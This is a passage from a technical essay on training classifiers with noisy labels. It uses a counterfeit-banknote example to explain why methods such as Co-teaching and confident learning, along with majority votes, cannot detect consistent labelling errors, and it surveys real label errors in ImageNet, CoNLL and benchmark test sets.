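*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a procedure with two networks. Each network computes its loss on every example in a small batch and picks the examples with the lowest loss, and the other network trains on them. Han and colleagues introduced this exchange because a network that trains on its own selection tends to reinforce its own mistakes, whereas two networks that started differently will filter out different errors. Both networks keep almost everything at first. The discarded share rises over the first ten passes through the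 data until it equals the estimated share of wrong labels, so that most wrong labels are gone before either network has memorised them.

In one test with handwritten digits, 45% of the labels in each class were changed to one other class. Ordinary training reached 56.5% accuracy and Co-teaching reached 87.6%. When half of the labels were wrong and the errors were spread evenly over the other classes, ordinary training reached 66.1% and Co-teaching reached 91.3%.

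In the banknote example, Co-teaching would discard 10 of the 100 notes, because 10% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are random, a network that has learned the general difference between genuine notes and fakes will have its highest losses on the 10 fakes labelled "real". In the ideal case, discarding them leaves 90 correctly labelled notes.

If the errors are consistent, the convincing fakes look like genuine notes and have the same label. The pattern that fits one group fits the other from the start of training, so both have a low loss. The method still has to discard 10 notes, so it discards correctly labelled ones, perhaps worn genuine notes or the better of the crude fakes. That leaves 80 right labels and 10 wrong ones, and the share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 11%.

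An exception could arise if every fake, crude or convincing, lacked a watermark that shows up in the scans but that the labellers never look at. A network might then learn early on that notes without the watermark are labelled "fake", because 30 of the 40 fakes are. The convincing fakes would have a high loss, and selection would rightly remove them. This depends on which pattern is easiest for the network to learn, so the method would be relying on a helpful inductive bias.

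Even perfect selection of the correctly labelled examples would not single out the intended concept. Chen and colleagues point out that under class-conditional noise, these examples cover the same range of inputs as the whole class, only more thinly, but under input-dependent noise some kinds of item may be missing from them altogether. A perfect selector would remove the 10 convincing fakes and leave the earlier training set of 90 notes, which the intended and disjunctive concepts fit equally well.

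Chen and colleagues also tested how well the early-learning pattern holds when errors depend on the input. They trained a network on clean labels, found the images it most often confused with another class, and gave those images the other class's label. Networks fitted these wrong labels more easily than the same number of uniformly random ones, and their best test accuracy during training was much lower. On handwritten digits, accuracy began to fall almost as soon as training started. Chen and colleagues concluded that the early-learning effect still exists under such noise but is weaker.

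SEAL builds on the observation that a network's output for the true class sometimes rises for a while before the network memorises the wrong label. It averages the network's outputs for each item over the whole of training, then trains a new network on the averages. This can correct a wrong label if the network wavers between classes during training. But if the network classifies a convincing fake as genuine throughout, the average is as wrong as the label.

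More recently, Islam and colleagues compared two sources of input-dependent noise. For the first, they damaged photographs with effects such as blur or low contrast and had four trained models label the damaged versions. The second was an existing benchmark in which imperfect models label undamaged photographs. In both settings discussed below, about 47% of the labels were wrong.

| Source of the wrong labels | Training images | Ordinary training | Co-teaching |
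|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect models, undamaged photographs | Undamaged | 63.3% | 65.8% |
| Very low contrast | Undamaged | 59.1% | 42.8% |
| Very low contrast | Damaged | 51.4% | 22.1% |

At very low contrast, many animals and objects became dark shapes that the models labelled as cats, and only 26% of the images labelled "cat" were cats. Islam and colleagues explain that a wrong label can fit the damaged image, so its loss is no higher than that of a correct label, and Co-teaching then keeps wrong labels and discards correct ones. This can't be the whole explanation, since Co-teaching also did worse than ordinary training on the undamaged photographs. The concentration of errors in one class, which they also mention as a cause, probably matters too.

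The failure appeared only at high noise rates. When simulated snow made about 19% of the labels wrong, Co-teaching scored 84.3% and ordinary training 78.9%, so selection can still help when errors depend on the input. But these figures are averages over all images, and a high average can hide a small region where the classifier is always wrong. For example, a banknote classifier with the disjunctive concept is still 90% accurate.

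Islam and colleagues also tested DivideMix, a widely used method that splits examples into low-loss and high-loss groups and ignores the labels of the high-loss group but still uses its images. It scored 57.8% with the imperfect models and 45.2% with low contrast. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because DivideMix was about 15 points behind ordinary training even when only 11% of the labels were wrong, so something other than the structure of the noise must have hurt its performance.

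### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, separated the search for wrong labels from the final training. Their method has five steps:

1. Divide the data into four parts, and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the other three. No prediction then depends on the item's own label.
2. For each class, take all the items with that label and average the predicted probability of the label. This average is the threshold for the class.
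3. For each item, find the classes whose predicted probability reaches their threshold, and choose the most probable of them. If it differs from the item's label, flag the item.
4. Use the counts of flagged items to estimate how often each class receives each label.
5. Remove the flagged items and train again, with extra weight for classes that lost many items.

The thresholds vary by class because models are often more confident about some classes than others. A fixed cut-off of 50% would flag too many items in one class and too few in another.

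On the banknotes with random errors, a well-trained model gives genuine notes a probability of 1 for the label "real" and fakes a probability of 0.25. The 70 notes labelled "real" are 60 genuine notes and 10 fakes, so the threshold for "real" is (60 × 1 + 10 × 0.25) / 70, or about 0.89. The 30 notes labelled "fake" each have a probability of 0.75 for that label, so the threshold for "fake" is 0.75. A fake labelled "real" also has a probability of 0.75 for "fake", which meets that threshold, and its probability of 0.25 for "real" is well below 0.89, so the method flags all 10 such notes and no others.

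With consistent errors, the model gives both genuine notes and convincing fakes a probability of 1 for "real", and crude fakes a probability of 1 for "fake". Both thresholds are therefore 1. Each note reaches only the threshold for the label it was given, so the method flags nothing and estimates that the dataset has no errors. Holding out a quarter of the data doesn't help, because each model still trains on seven or eight of the 10 convincing fakes and learns from them to label such notes "real".

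Northcutt and colleagues proved that their method finds the errors exactly if the noise is class-conditional, each class receives its own label more often than any other, and the model's probabilities are close enough to the true ones. The consistent errors on the banknotes are not class-conditional, and a better model cannot make up for that, because the more accurately it predicts the labels, the higher the probability it assigns to the label "real" for convincing fakes.

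Confident learning has become a standard tool through the software package Cleanlab, and it often works well on errors made by people. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports tests on several versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Some versions had labels from human annotators, and others had randomly changed labels. The method ranked wrong labels as more suspect than right ones 97% to almost 100% of the time, and its estimates of the number of errors ranged from 70% to 101% of the true number. On a human-labelled collection with 100 classes, it estimated an error rate of 34.7%, when the true rate was 41.3%.

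These results suggest that many human errors are irregular enough for a model to detect. They don't show how many consistent errors the method misses, because errors are counted against reference labels, which may contain the same mistakes. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) reports that in its experiments confident learning flagged few correct labels but missed many wrong ones. An unflagged item may therefore still have a wrong label, even where the assumptions roughly hold.

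Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, encountered this problem in a dataset of 400,000 scanned documents. The dataset's creators had never defined its categories, so many of the errors were consistent, such as memos filed as letters. Larson and Leach found that a model trained on these labels was confident in the wrong labels, which made confident learning unsuitable for estimating the error rate. Instead, seven volunteers inspected every document, which took about two years.

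Some of the scans in their audit are just a placeholder page with the words "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", which belongs in no category. Most copies are labeled "advertisement", including 43 of the 54 in the test set, and the other 11 have different labels. All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54. A method that looks for disagreement between predictions and labels would tend to flag the 11 and pass the 43, although all 54 labels are wrong.

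Changing the details of the detector is unlikely to help. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) describes many detectors as combinations of three choices: whether the model has trained on the item it judges, how to measure disagreement between its output and the label, and how to combine the measurements made during training. The low-loss rule in Co-teaching and the flags in confident learning both fit this scheme. No combination was best in every test. The most reliable one averaged the model's probabilities over all of training and measured how far the probability of the most likely other class exceeded that of the given label. But every combination relies on disagreement between the model and the label, so none has anything to measure if the model agrees with the label on convincing fakes throughout training.

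### What methods for input-dependent errors add

The correction formula still works when the chance of an error varies between notes, provided that each note has its own b. With a = 0, it becomes

q = (r − b) / (1 − b).

The labels determine only r, and many combinations of q and b produce the same r. A fake that labellers always accept has r = 1, but so does a genuine note, whatever the value of b. Methods for input-dependent noise need a further assumption to distinguish these cases.

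A common assumption is that the true label is the most likely one for every item. For the banknotes, this means that labellers catch each fake more often than they miss it. Suppose they accept 20% of crude fakes and 40% of convincing ones. The average is still 25%, and the errors depend on the item, but "fake" is the most likely label for every fake. A flexible network with enough data will then learn the intended concept without correction. Patrini and colleagues cite earlier results in which the Bayes classifier stays the same even though the noise depends on the input.

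If labellers accept every convincing fake note, the assumption that the most likely label is correct is false, and relying on it is worse than making no assumption. The most likely label for these fakes is "real", so anyone who trusts the assumption has to conclude that they are genuine. The labels would be the same if the notes were genuine, so the error can't be detected from the labels alone.

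Benchmarks may make methods for input-dependent noise look more reliable than they are. According to *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), researchers commonly simulate such noise by giving each image its own probability of error, based on its features, and then drawing a label at random. Two very similar images can therefore get different labels, and often one of them is labeled correctly, whereas convincing fakes never are. The medical benchmark instead generates errors from a model's predictions and uncertainty. This seems closer to how people make mistakes, though the images that are hard for a model may not be the ones that are hard for a doctor.

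Another assumption is that similar items have similar transition matrices. Chen and colleagues describe a version by Xia and colleagues, in which the noise depends on the parts of an item. A banknote's parts might be the portrait, the hologram and the paper. A method could estimate a matrix for each part and combine them into one for the whole note.

The estimates have to start from notes whose true class is clear. In the banknote example, the only obvious fakes are the crude ones, which labellers never accept. If the method assumes that similar fakes have similar error rates, it will also assign the convincing fakes an error rate of zero. With b = 0, the formula returns q = r = 1, so the convincing fakes are again classed as genuine.

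The assumption would be more useful if the training set contained fakes of every quality. Suppose labellers accept 10% of poor fakes, 50% of average ones and 90% of good ones. An engineer who knew the true class of some notes could use this trend to estimate b for notes of any appearance. If b is 0.9 for notes that look a certain way, and 96% of those notes have the label "real", then q = (0.96 − 0.9) / 0.1, or 0.6. This works in principle, but dividing by 0.1 makes any error in the share of "real" labels ten times larger. If the true share were 94% instead of 96%, q would be 0.4, and the verdict would change from genuine to fake.

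As b approaches 1, the magnification grows without limit, and at b = 1 the formula gives 0/0. So even someone who knew the exact transition matrix for the convincing fakes could not recover their true class from their labels. Engineers could still learn from the matrix that the labels on those notes carry no information. They could then discard those labels and train on the other 90 notes, but the two concepts would again fit the training data equally well.

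A different kind of method collects extra information from the labellers. Berthon and colleagues proposed using a confidence score for each label, which estimates the probability that the label is right. If a cashier labels a worn note "real" with 60% confidence, training can treat the note as 60% real and 40% fake. Islam and colleagues cite this approach among the early work on input-dependent noise.

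This could correct the label on a convincing fake only if the score were close to zero. But a labeller who chooses between two classes will be at least 50% confident in the one she picks, since otherwise she would pick the other, so an honest score can weaken a label but can't reverse it. And if she can't see any difference between a convincing fake and a genuine note, she will give both the same score. A model could supply the scores instead, but it would need some correct labels on convincing fakes to learn to give the wrong ones low scores.

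Confidence scores would be more useful if labellers had doubts that the labels don't show. Suppose cashiers accept every convincing fake but are only 60% sure about them, compared with 95% for ordinary genuine notes. The labels would be as wrong as before, and a classifier trained on the scores would still lean towards accepting the fakes. But the low scores would identify a small group of notes to send to a laboratory. The group would probably include some worn genuine notes, which the laboratory could tell from the fakes.

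## Why label statistics cannot single out the intended concept

Loss correction, sample selection and confident learning all fail on the same ten convincing fakes. The training data fit two different concepts equally well, so no algorithm can determine from the data alone which one the designers intended.

### Two worlds with the same data

A bank and a retailer could use the same banknote training set for different purposes. The bank wants to detect genuine notes, so the labels on the convincing fakes are wrong. The retailer wants to predict which notes cashiers will accept, so its intended concept is "genuine or convincingly faked" and every label is right.

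| Kind of note | Share of notes | Label | Should the bank's classifier accept it? | Should the retailer's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.60 | "real" | Yes | Yes |
| Crude fake | 0.30 | "fake" | No | No |
| Convincing fake | 0.10 | "real" | No | Yes |

The worlds differ only in the last two columns, which no training algorithm receives. The inputs and labels have the same joint distribution in both worlds, so a note with a given appearance and label is equally likely in either. A training algorithm turns a sample from this distribution into a classifier, perhaps using some random choices, so it produces any particular classifier with the same probability in both worlds.

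Suppose the resulting classifier accepts a convincing fake with probability s. Its error rate on such notes is s for the bank and 1 − s for the retailer. These rates add up to 1 whatever s is, so collecting more notes doesn't change the sum. Since convincing fakes are a tenth of all notes, they contribute a total of 0.10 to the two overall error rates, so at least one project has an error rate of 0.05 or more.

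The argument also applies to anything else engineers might compute from the data. Testing on held-out labels, comparing several networks or adding unlabelled notes would give the same results for the bank as for the retailer.

Learning theorists call this way of proving impossibility the method of induced distributions. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, illustrates it with a classic result by Kearns and Li. Two concepts agree on a common input and disagree on a rare one, which makes up a share ε of the data. An adversary replaces a random fraction of the examples with wrongly labeled copies of the rare input. If that fraction is ε/(1 + ε), the rare input appears equally often with each label, whichever concept is the true one. For ε = 0.10, replacing 1 example in 11 is enough to prevent any algorithm from guaranteeing an error rate below 10%.

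An adversary who can change only labels, and only on randomly chosen examples, is much weaker. Diochnos explains that a learner can then tolerate any rate of tampering below one half, because the correct label is still the more common one on every input. The cashiers mislabel only 10% of notes, but all their mistakes fall on one kind of note, where the error rate is 100%. Diochnos uses "noise" only for errors at random locations, and "poisoning" for errors whose locations an attacker chooses. Consistent misidentification is closer to poisoning by that test, though nobody intends harm.

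With random errors, each new note provides a little evidence about which concept is right. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) calculates how much. If two concepts differ on a share Δ of inputs and every label has a probability η of being wrong, the average evidence per example is

Δ (1 − 2η) log((1 − η)/η).

For Δ = 0.10 and η = 0.25, the evidence per example is about 0.055. If the total over all examples is at most 0.5, every method has at least a one in four chance of choosing the wrong concept in one of the two cases. With these values, the bound applies to samples of up to nine notes, but not to larger ones. Between the bank's world and the retailer's, the evidence per example is zero, so the bound applies to samples of any size.

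### What the labels leave open

The same ambiguity affects notes on which the labellers disagree. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2023) gives an example that also applies to banknotes. Suppose labellers accept 70% of the notes with a certain stain. All of these notes may be genuine, and the labellers wrongly reject 30% of them. Or only 70% may be genuine, and the labellers reject 10% of the genuine notes and accept 23.3% of the fakes, which gives the same acceptance rate (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.233 × 0.3 ≈ 0.7).

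Zhu and colleagues show that, whatever the true classes are, some pattern of errors would produce the observed labels. For instance, the labellers might choose a label from a banknote's appearance alone, with the same probabilities whether the note is genuine or fake. Without some assumption about the labellers, the labels don't even rule out that "real" means "counterfeit".

Theorists therefore assume that labels are informative. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires that, for every input, the chance a of mislabelling a genuine item and the chance b of mislabelling a fake add up to less than 1. For notes that labellers always accept, this implies that the convincing fakes must be genuine, as does assuming that the most likely label is correct. This is the retailer's world, so a bank that relied on the assumption would get the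 wrong concept.

### Relative signal strength

Zhu and colleagues turned the ambiguity into a quantity that one can define for each input. Their relative signal strength compares how clearly the labels favour one class with how clearly the truth does. Let r be the probability that a note with a given appearance has the label "real", and q the probability that it is genuine. For two classes, the strength is

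(r − 1/2) / (q − 1/2), or 0 if this is negative.

| Kind of note | q | r | Relative signal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any fake, random errors | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Crude fake, consistent errors | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Convincing fake, consistent errors | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Smudged note, random errors | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0 |

The general definition uses the most probable label's lead over each other label. Suppose an item certainly belongs to the second of three classes, and the three labels have probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The second label leads the first by 0.3 and the third by 0.5, while the second class's true probability leads each of the others by 1. Dividing the label leads by the true leads gives 0.3 and 0.5, and the strength is the smaller ratio, 0.3.

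Apart from ties, the strength is zero exactly in the region of disagreement, where the best classifier for the labels differs from the best classifier for the true classes. If the most probable label is not the most probable class, the ratio for that label is 0, because its numerator is the label's lead over itself, which is 0, and its denominator is the most probable class's lead over it, which is positive. If the two match, every ratio is positive. A tie for the most probable label also makes the strength zero if only one of the tied labels is the most probable class.

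The change from weak signal to none is abrupt. If labellers accept a certain kind of fake 45% of the time, its signal strength is 0.1. The theory's error term is then ten times larger than at full strength, but a hundred times as many notes would bring it back down. If labellers accept the same fakes 55% of the time, the strength is 0, and more data only makes a learner more confident in the wrong answer.

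### How well any method can do

Zhu and colleagues then asked what a learner can guarantee if it knows only that the signal strength exceeds some value κ on all but a share ε of the inputs. They measured excess error, which is the error rate on the true classes minus that of the best possible classifier. With K classes and n training examples, every method has an expected excess error, on some problem of this kind, of at least

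(K − 1)/K × ε + a term proportional to 1/(κ√n).

Plain training that ignores the noise has an excess error of at most

ε + a term proportional to √V/(κ√n), apart from logarithmic factors,

where V measures the complexity of the family of classifiers. This second bound assumes that the family includes the best classifier for the labels.

In the banknote example with consistent errors, κ can be any value below 1, and ε is 0.10. With enough data, only the first term of each bound matters, so the lower bound is 0.05 and the upper bound is 0.10. Plain training reaches the upper bound because it learns the disjunctive concept and misclassifies every convincing fake.

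The lower bound comes from the same kind of reasoning as the two-worlds argument. If K classes are equally compatible with the labels, a guess is right one time in K. The bounds differ because a learner that knew which notes were in the region of disagreement could label each one by coin toss and be right about half the time. Zhu and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume a learner knows this. With ten classes, the gap between the bounds almost closes, since a random guess is wrong nine times out of ten.

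The upper bound holds because excess label error limits excess true error wherever the signal is strong. On a fake note with random label errors, accepting the note disagrees with 75% of labels and rejecting it disagrees with 25%, so a wrong decision adds 0.5 to the label error and 1 to the true error. A classifier whose label error is 0.01 above the minimum can therefore have an excess true error of at most 0.02 on such notes. Label error gives no such limit in the region of disagreement, so the proof assumes that the classifier gets everything there wrong.

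The theory also explains why plain training often works despite very bad labels. With ten classes and errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, the right label is still the most common one until 90% of labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this with a small network trained on handwritten digits, whose accuracy collapsed only near that point. In the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs labeled by humans, 40.21% of the labels are wrong, but they estimated that the region without signal covers only about 4% of the images. A simple classifier trained on these uncorrected labels, using image features from a network trained without labels, reached 95.71% accuracy. On the less noisy versions, it reached 98.65% to 98.80%.

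The loss of about three percentage points fits an ε of 4%, though the estimate is rough. Zhu and colleagues obtained the estimate by training one classifier on clean labels and another on noisy ones, then comparing their predicted probabilities. A bank with only its cashiers' labels could not make this comparison.

### A second impossibility result

Labels that are at least somewhat informative about every item are not always enough, as Im and Grigas (2023) proved in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*. They assumed that the two error rates, a and b, add up to no more than some ρ below 1 for every input. Under this assumption, no method can guarantee an expected excess error below ρ/16, however many labels it has. Plain training has an excess error of at most 3ρ, plus a term that vanishes as the sample grows.

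Their proof uses three kinds of item, which could be clean notes that are certainly genuine, crude notes that are certainly fake, and washed notes that may be genuine or fake. For ρ = 0.5, the two cases for the washed notes are as follows.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of washed notes that are genuine | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Genuine ones that labellers reject | 1/4 | 0 |
| Fake ones that labellers accept | 0 | 1/4 |
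| Washed notes with the label "real" | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The best decision is to accept washed notes in the first case and reject them in the second, but the labels have the same distribution in both. In either case, a genuine washed note is more likely to be labelled "real" than a fake one, so the labels are informative about individual notes, but they don't show which class is more common. Clear examples of each class don't help either, because they only show how often labellers err on clear notes, not on washed ones.

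This result strengthens the case against relying on labels alone, since it doesn't need labellers who are always wrong about something. It is less useful than Zhu and colleagues' result as a measure of the damage. For ρ = 0.5, the bounds are about 0.03 and 1.5, and the upper bound is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Also, ρ has to cover the worst kind of note, however rare, whereas ε measures how common the problem notes are. The convincing fakes fall just outside Im and Grigas's assumption because the error rates for these fakes add up to exactly 1.

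### What "worst case" rules out

These lower bounds limit what a method can guarantee across a class of problems, and don't predict its result on any one problem. A learner can still find a classifier that rejects every convincing fake, which has no excess error for the bank and 0.10 for the retailer. But if it does, something other than the labels must have favoured "genuine", perhaps a tendency to rely on the watermark. The same tendency would have misled the learner in the retailer's project.

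The bounds imply that no method can work for both projects, and that a method that fails for the bank will still fail with more labels of the same kind. They also imply that the bank cannot find out which situation it is in by testing the labels.

Plain training accepts every convincing fake, so calling it "nearly optimal" can make it sound better than it is. The term means that no method can guarantee less than half its excess error. Even halving that error by tossing a coin for each convincing fake would not be good enough for the bank. An error rate of 0.10 here means that the classifier accepts a quarter of all counterfeits.

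The result depends on what the learner may assume. If the bank knows that errors are class-conditional and knows their rates, far fewer problems are possible, and loss correction does better than plain training on the smudged notes. This is consistent with the lower bound, which applies to learners without that knowledge.

Finally, the theorems assume that notes in use have the same distribution as notes in training. If counterfeiters discover which fakes the classifier accepts, they will make more of them, and the error rate could rise well above 0.10. If the training set contains no convincing fakes, ε is 0 and the upper bound guarantees almost perfect results. But that guarantee covers only notes like those in training, where the bank's concept and the retailer's agree.

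### Why more labellers do not help

A majority vote reduces random errors but not shared ones. Suppose again that each labeller accepts 25% of fakes. If their errors are independent, the majority of five is wrong about a fake only when at least three of them are, which happens about 10% of the time:

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104.

If they all accept the convincing fakes and reject the crude ones, the vote is exactly as wrong as each of them is alone.

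| Labellers | Wrong majority on fakes, independent errors | Unanimous on fakes, independent errors | Wrong majority on fakes, shared blind spot | Unanimous on fakes, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.6% | 43.8% | 25% | 100% |
| 5 | 10.4% | 23.8% | 25% | 100% |
| 9 | 4.9% | 7.5% | 25% | 100% |

A manager who judged the two teams of five by their agreement would choose the wrong one.

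Real labellers usually fall somewhere in between. *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions* (2020) reports that different people often make the same mistake, such as labelling photographs of a street as "inside city", so the majority is not necessarily right. A standard formula expresses the effect as a number of independent labellers. If k labellers are equally good and the average correlation between the errors of two of them is c, they are worth

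k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent ones. This is k if the errors are uncorrelated and 1 if they are identical.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this for nine language models that judged 1,000 items. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18 independent judges. An unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On about half of these items, the judges wrongly chose "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5% of all items.

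In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten language-model judges provided about as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and varying the model families, prompts or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors. Labellers with different blind spots would help, but models from different companies may still share them. The 3.51 figure is also an average over items, so such a panel may be equivalent to several more judges on most items but only one on items where the judges share a blind spot.

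### What several labels per item can reveal

If several labellers label the same items and err independently, the pattern of their agreements reveals how often they err, even when nobody knows the right answers. The usual model, which Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979, gives each labeller a separate transition matrix and assumes that the labels on an item are independent given its true class. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this assumption debatable.

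Suppose three labellers check 1,000 notes, 600 genuine and 400 fake. Each labeller accepts every genuine note and a quarter of the fakes.

| "Real" labels on the note | Notes, independent errors (average) | Notes, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 606 | 700 |
| 2 | 56 | 0 |
| 1 | 169 | 0 |
| 0 | 169 | 300 |

If the errors are independent and a statistician knows that the labellers never reject genuine notes, the statistician can infer that any note with mixed labels is a fake. A fake gets two "real" labels with probability 3b²(1 − b) and one with probability 3b(1 − b)², so the expected ratio of the two counts is b/(1 − b). The observed counts are 56 and 169, a ratio of about 1 to 3, which gives b = 0.25. All three labellers reject a fake with probability 0.75³, or 0.42, so the 169 notes that they all rejected imply about 400 fakes.

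When the labellers share the blind spot, no note gets mixed labels, and the counts match those of three perfect labellers who checked 700 genuine notes and 300 fakes.

If the labellers might also reject genuine notes, the three unknowns are a, b and the share of genuine notes. Two labels per note give only two independent numbers, but three labels give three, because they produce four counts with a fixed total. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, generalise this to at least 2C − 1 labels per item for C classes. Even then, we can distinguish the two groups but can't tell from the labels which is which. As Liu and colleagues point out, labels with an 80% error rate look the same as labels with a 20% error rate and the class names swapped. Choosing between the two requires an assumption, usually that labellers are right more often than wrong.

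The mathematician Joseph Kruskal found a general condition in the 1970s, which Liu and colleagues applied to noisy labels. Write each labeller's transition matrix with one row for each true class. Its Kruskal rank is the largest number m such that any m of its rows are linearly independent. With K classes and p labellers whose errors are independent, the labels determine the matrices and the class shares, up to a swap of names, if the Kruskal ranks add up to at least

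2K + p − 1.

For two classes and three labellers, the ranks must sum to at least 6. In the example with independent errors, each labeller's rows are (1, 0) for genuine notes and (0.25, 0.75) for fakes. Neither row is a multiple of the other, so each labeller's rank is 2 and the sum is exactly 6.

If we consider only notes that look genuine, some of which are convincing fakes, labellers accept them all. Both rows are then (1, 0), each rank is 1, and the sum is 3. Hiring more labellers with the same blind spot never meets the requirement, because with p labellers the sum is p and the required total is p + 3.

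Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not always necessary, so failing to meet it doesn't by itself prove that the task is impossible. Here the task is impossible because both classes always produce the same labels, so any mixture of them would look the same. The condition holds for almost all parameter values, according to *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008), but the exceptions include every case in which two rows are equal, which happens whenever labellers can't see any difference between the classes.

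Pooling all the fakes makes each labeller's rows (1, 0) and (0.25, 0.75) again, and the ranks add up to 6. But the labellers' errors are no longer independent, because if one labeller accepts a fake, the others do too. In *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) studied a related problem, in which images have several tags, such as "fish" and "water". They proved that three noisy tags are not enough to recover a tag's transition matrix if the other two still depend on each other once that tag's true value is fixed.

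Nguyen and colleagues proposed obtaining extra labels more cheaply by generating them from the labels of similar items. The nearest neighbours of a convincing fake are genuine notes and other convincing fakes, so every generated label would also be "real".

Replacing one of the three labellers with someone who catches a few convincing fakes would raise the sum of the ranks from 3 to 4. That is still too low, because the other two labellers provide no information on these notes. A single informative label leaves the same ambiguity as it did with the stained notes. The new labeller would at least disagree with the others on some notes, which would give the bank a reason to examine those notes by other means.

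## Consistent errors in real datasets and what networks learn from them

In the banknote example, the convincing fakes always fool every labeller. Real labelling errors are rarely so consistent, but several widely used datasets contain errors mainly in recognisable kinds of item. Networks trained on these labels repeat many of the errors, mostly for kinds of item that usually get the wrong label.

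### Wild animals in ImageNet

ImageNet-1k is a collection of photographs, sorted into 1,000 classes, that researchers have long used to train and compare image classifiers. Its creators found candidate pictures through Google Image Search, and members of the public without special knowledge of animals then checked them. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick had 20 wildlife specialists check the 269 classes of wild animals in the validation set, which is used for testing. The specialists found that 12.3% of the 13,450 images had the wrong label, with rates ranging from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles.

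At least half of the images were mislabeled in 16 classes, and around 90% or more were mislabeled in five. If the errors had been spread evenly, each class of 50 images would have had about six.

| Class | Images with the wrong label | What most of them show |
|---|---|---|
| Black-footed ferret | Over 95% | Domestic ferrets |
| Kit fox | 92% | Young foxes of other species |
| European goldfinch | 90% | American goldfinches |
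| Centipede | 60% | Millipedes and furry caterpillars |
| Leaf beetle | 52% | Other beetles sitting on leaves |
| Crane | 22% | Herons and egrets |

Some of these errors come from names. A young fox of any species is called a kit, but the kit fox is a separate species. Other errors come from how common the animals are. Black-footed ferrets are endangered and nocturnal, so the image search probably returned mostly pet ferrets, and the people who checked the results accepted them.

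The ferret labels are further from the intended concept than the banknote labels. Of the 70 notes labelled "real", 60 are genuine, but only one or two of the 50 images labelled "black-footed ferret" show black-footed ferrets. The label fits domestic ferrets far better. The errors among the images labelled "crane" may do less harm. Many of them show an egret that has its own class in ImageNet, and if most pictures of that egret are labelled "egret", a network should still learn to classify it correctly.

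The specialists also noted whether each picture showed a real animal. About 190 images (1.4%) showed a drawing, sculpture, toy or other likeness instead, and Luccioni and Rolnick counted these separately from the wrong labels. These images are the closest the dataset has to fakes labelled "real", though a person who accepts a stuffed toy under an animal's name probably hasn't been fooled and may think the name covers likenesses too. The effect on training is the same either way, because the labels fit "animal or likeness of one" better than "animal".

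### Football clubs labelled as places

CoNLL is a collection of Reuters news stories in which annotators marked the names of people, places and organisations. *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (Jain, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) describes a recurring error in these annotations. When a football club's name includes a city's name, annotators often marked the city as a place, although the whole name refers to an organisation. Networks trained on these stories make similar mistakes on new ones, for example with "Manchester United".

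To trace such mistakes to their source, Jain and colleagues estimated influence, which is how much removing a training label would change the loss on a given prediction. They tested the method on a copy of CoNLL in which other researchers had corrected the sports names. They put the error back into 20 of the 105 football stories and gave random labels to the names in 100 other stories. Ranking the stories by loss was slightly better than influence at finding the random errors. Influence was much better at finding the consistent ones, but it relied on ten correctly labeled football stories for comparison.

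They found another case in a set of medical abstracts, where crowd workers had marked the treatments that patients received. The workers sometimes included the dose and sometimes left it out. Medical professionals, who labelled the test set, always left it out, so networks trained on the workers' labels appeared to make errors on doses. For 98% of these errors, the influence method found training examples that were inconsistent about whether the dose was labelled as part of the treatment. This suggests that the labels caused the errors, since doses are not hard to recognise.

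Jain and colleagues also inserted an artificial marker into training stories to signal that the next word was a person's name. When they later inserted the marker at random places in new text, the network labelled every word that followed it as a person. The network had learned to rely on a simple cue that predicted the label, even though the cue had nothing to do with people.

### An audit of ten test sets

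Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for errors in the test sets of ten popular image, text and audio datasets. They used confident learning to flag suspicious labels, then had five crowd workers judge each flagged item, or a sample of them in the largest datasets. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. The workers rejected about half of the labels they judged. The test sets had an average error rate of at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches.

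These are minimum figures, because the workers saw only what the algorithm had flagged. For ImageNet, experts also examined a sample of both flagged and unflagged images, spending about 67 seconds on each label, compared with five for crowd workers. They found a problem with 16% of the unflagged images. Since the algorithm had left 89% of all images unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate for ImageNet from 6% to nearly 20%. Most of the difference comes from images that fit two classes at once (9.1% of the unflagged images) or neither of the two on offer (3.7%). Only 3.2% clearly belonged to a different class.

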